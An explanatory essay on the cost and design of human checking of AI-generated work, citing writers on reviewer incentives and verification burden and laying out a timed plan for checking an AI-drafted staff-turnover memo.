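Employers can undermine their own checking rules by how they reward people. In *The Verification Shift*, an opinion piece from the University of Hong Kong, Fahn and Gong (2026) argue that a reviewer rewarded mainly for speed will approve work without properly examining it. They also warn against treating review as a junior task, because a reviewer has to understand the work well enough to challenge it. Because experienced people have little time, Fahn and Gong would send them the outputs where errors would do the most damage and hold them responsible for what they approve. They offer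 no data, but their argument about rewards is consistent with the maze experiments, in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Holding reviewers responsible can also lead to far too much checking if they are penalised for every missed error but not for delay.

### When checking costs more than it saves

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that time spent checking can cancel out the time AI saves. Feigh says a writer usually knows when a draft is good enough, but a checker can't easily tell when to stop because they don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Finding an error also starts another round of correcting and rechecking, while finding nothing can feel like wasted effort.

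Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them. But it timed whole tasks, including writing prompts and waiting for the AI, so the 19% doesn't measure time spent checking. It also used tools from early 2025. Feigh also cites research that found real productivity gains in office work, and says the studies don't establish a universal "tax" on AI use.

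She also cites a study in which seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed help most. In another study she cites, people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. This is a reason to check early the parts that everything else depends on, before a correction means rewriting the whole document.

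In theory, Lijo's model can be used to work out when to stop checking, but it requires an error rate that most people don't know. A simpler solution is to decide on the checks before starting and stop when they are done, unless one finds a problem. A short list may still contain the wrong checks, so somebody should occasionally audit work that has passed it. Cunningham's machine-verified checklists could take over some of the items, but a person would still have to choose what goes on the list.

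### A plan for the turnover memo

The analyst with the memo on staff turnover can do most of this in about 15 minutes. Before she opens the chatbot, she spends a minute writing down how she would calculate turnover and roughly how many people she thinks left. She keeps both out of the prompt. Then she asks the AI for a draft with the evidence for each item. The times below are guesses.

| Item | What the AI supplies | What she does | Minutes |
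| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | The handbook's definition of turnover, with the page number | Reads that page and redoes the calculation | 2 |
| Figure | A list of the 27 leavers with their leaving dates | Counts the leavers in the personnel records and compares the total with the change in headcount | 3 |
| Citation | A link to the article and the sentence that reports the result | Opens the article and reads the sentence and the paragraphs around it | 5 |

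She checks the formula first because a mistake in it would change the conclusion and could spread to every later memo that copies it. If the AI can't supply a handbook page or a link, she knows what to check more closely.

After these checks, she gives the memo and its sources to a new session of the AI and asks what might be wrong with them. She allows two minutes for this and follows up only the objections she can settle by opening a source or redoing a calculation. Because this step comes last, a reassuring answer can't lead her to skip the other checks.

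The plan takes 13 minutes. If prompting the AI and reading its draft took another ten, she saves 37 minutes on a page that would have taken her an hour to write herself. If she could have written it in 20 minutes, she would have finished three minutes sooner without the AI.

How much of the plan she needs depends on who will use the memo. If a colleague only wants to know last year's turnover, she can delete the sentence about exit interviews, which saves five minutes and removes the risk of a wrong citation. If the board will use the memo to decide whether to pay for exit interviews, the citation is the most important part, and she should read the whole article and ask someone who knows the research whether the study is any good.

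Her manager can make the plan harder to skip by asking her to attach one line to each memo saying what she checked and against which source. MIDAS recommends a similar record for researchers. Once a month, a colleague picks one approved memo at random and repeats the checks. If the colleague finds the wrong denominator, the record will help show whether the analyst never opened the handbook or opened it and misread the definition. She may need more time in the first case and a clearer handbook in the second.
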